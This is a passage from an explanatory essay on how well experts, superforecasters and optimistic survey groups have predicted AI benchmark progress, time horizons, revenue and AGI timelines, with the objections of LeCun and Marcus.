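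Researchers at the companies see unreleased models, which may justify their confidence, but they also chose to work where people expect rapid progress. The sample isn't representative in any case. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

Twenty of the researchers had a clear view on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep them private, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons given for secrecy were keeping an advantage over competitors and using scarce chips for research instead of serving customers. Those who expected release pointed to the companies' need for revenue. Both pressures were visible in 2026, when Anthropic used unreleased models internally while OpenAI sold Astra with restrictions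 on its hacking ability.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both additional computing and better algorithms. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

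If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it grows about three-million-fold in six years. Meeting this threshold would require the same growth in two years, or about 1,700-fold a year. The two-year period must also begin by January 2027 to end in time. METR later estimated that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which falls short of the required tripling unless progress before 2024 was much slower than in METR's comparison period.

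When both groups assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were close, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close that gap. Groups of eight and ten people are too small for precise figures, but the answers suggest that the superforecasters were more doubtful that such a speedup would quickly transform the world than that AI could speed up its own development.

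### Forecasts that were too slow

Panels have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

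The test had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the post, so the error is smaller than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Earlier models had together solved three. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (less than the four hours that Naam read off the chart). Reaching the forecast required about 10% more, which would take about a month even if horizons doubled only every seven months, so later models have almost certainly passed it. The median expert also expected an eight-hour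 horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. If horizons doubled every 3.6 to seven months from Mythos's test in March 2026, they would reach eight hours between August 2026 and January 2027.

Mathematics produced larger surprises. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament review calculates that, across this result and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent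 to a constant chance of about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within about a year of that forecast, though the official verdict is still years away.

In the same 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million, so forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't clearly beat simply extending the current trend. That result counts in favour of trend-based forecasts, such as those built on METR's chart, at least over a few years.

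### Forecasts that were too fast

A group that already expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviews predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

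| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

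The first two forecasts overestimated progress, the next two were almost exact and the last three underestimated it. The overestimate for software repairs was modest, and Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for it. The quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* also overestimated progress in 2025.

Forecasts about physical work have been further off. Published AI researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years, which didn't happen. They also expected AI to take more than 30 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers therefore misjudged both how fast AI would improve and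 which abilities would come first.

### What wrong benchmark forecasts say about AGI dates

Panels that underestimate progress on benchmarks may also predict AGI too late, depending on why they chose a late date.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected AI to master the main benchmarks in 2032 and automate most work in 2050, but AI mastered the benchmarks in 2026, after four years instead of ten. If the forecaster had allowed the 18 years between the two dates for work that benchmarks don't measure, such as dealing with clients, operating robots and reorganising firms, the error moves the automation date only to 2044. If the forecaster underestimated every kind of progress in the same proportion, those 18 years shrink to about seven and the automation date becomes 2033. The benchmark results can't show which correction is right.

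The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to think this way. They expected an eight-hour time horizon by 2030 but AGI only in 2050, so most of the time they expected before AGI comes after the eight-hour mark, where METR's measurements were starting to reach their limit. Reaching eight hours three years early shortens that time only slightly, unless the time horizon also predicts later progress towards AGI.

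Track records don't settle the matter either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected full automation by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Their timelines differ mainly because Erdil regards benchmark gains as a weaker sign of general ability, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades.

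Radiology shows the risk of predicting an occupation's future from AI's performance on one task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Software has since learned to read many kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Reading scans is only part of the job, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them.

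The revenue forecast is better evidence that late dates may be wrong, because customers pay for usefulness rather than benchmark scores. Even a group of optimists predicted only about half of the actual revenue. But frontier AI's annual revenue of roughly $100 billion by late 2026 is still well under 1% of what the world pays for human labour. The surprises justify moving a late forecast earlier, but how far depends on how much of the remaining work resembles what AI already does.

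### LeCun and Marcus reject the premise

Some sceptics think current methods will never lead to human-level AI, however fast the scores rise. This view is common among researchers. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. One reason he has given in lectures is that small error rates compound over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the steps of a job. If each token has one chance in 10,000 of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed only 37% of the time, and a much longer one almost never. This assumes that the errors can't be repaired, but models trained to reason go back and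 correct mistakes, and compilers and proof checkers find errors the models miss. Time horizons have grown from seconds to about a working week, which would hardly have been possible if mistakes accumulated as LeCun assumes.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out things children learn by seeing. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two million bytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. The child learns from this how objects move and what effects actions have, which people seldom write down. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and use it to plan, and after leaving Meta he founded a company to build them.

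This argument has held up better, as the slow progress of household robots suggests. It is weaker for work done on a computer. Companies train their models on images and video as well as text, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from visible results alone. Even if LeCun is right about the final design, language models might automate enough AI research to help people find it. His objection therefore applies more to forecasts that include physical work than to forecasts of automated AI research.

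Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data but fail unpredictably outside it. He also expects them to keep making things up because they have no explicit, dependable record of facts. He recommends combining them with symbolic systems that follow exact rules. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI.

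The best reply to Marcus is that AI has proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so it can't have found the answers in its training data. But it did some of its most convincing work with Lean, the kind of symbolic system he recommends adding. Marcus can fairly count this as support for his design, though it doesn't delay milestones for a company that already uses such tools. His complaint about reliability is still reasonable, since Astra gives a wrong answer about half the time when it doesn't know the right one.

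At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks they had listed. The tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases, mastering almost any new video game within hours, converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those odds, Brundage can expect to come out ahead only if the probability that AI can do at least eight is above about 91%.
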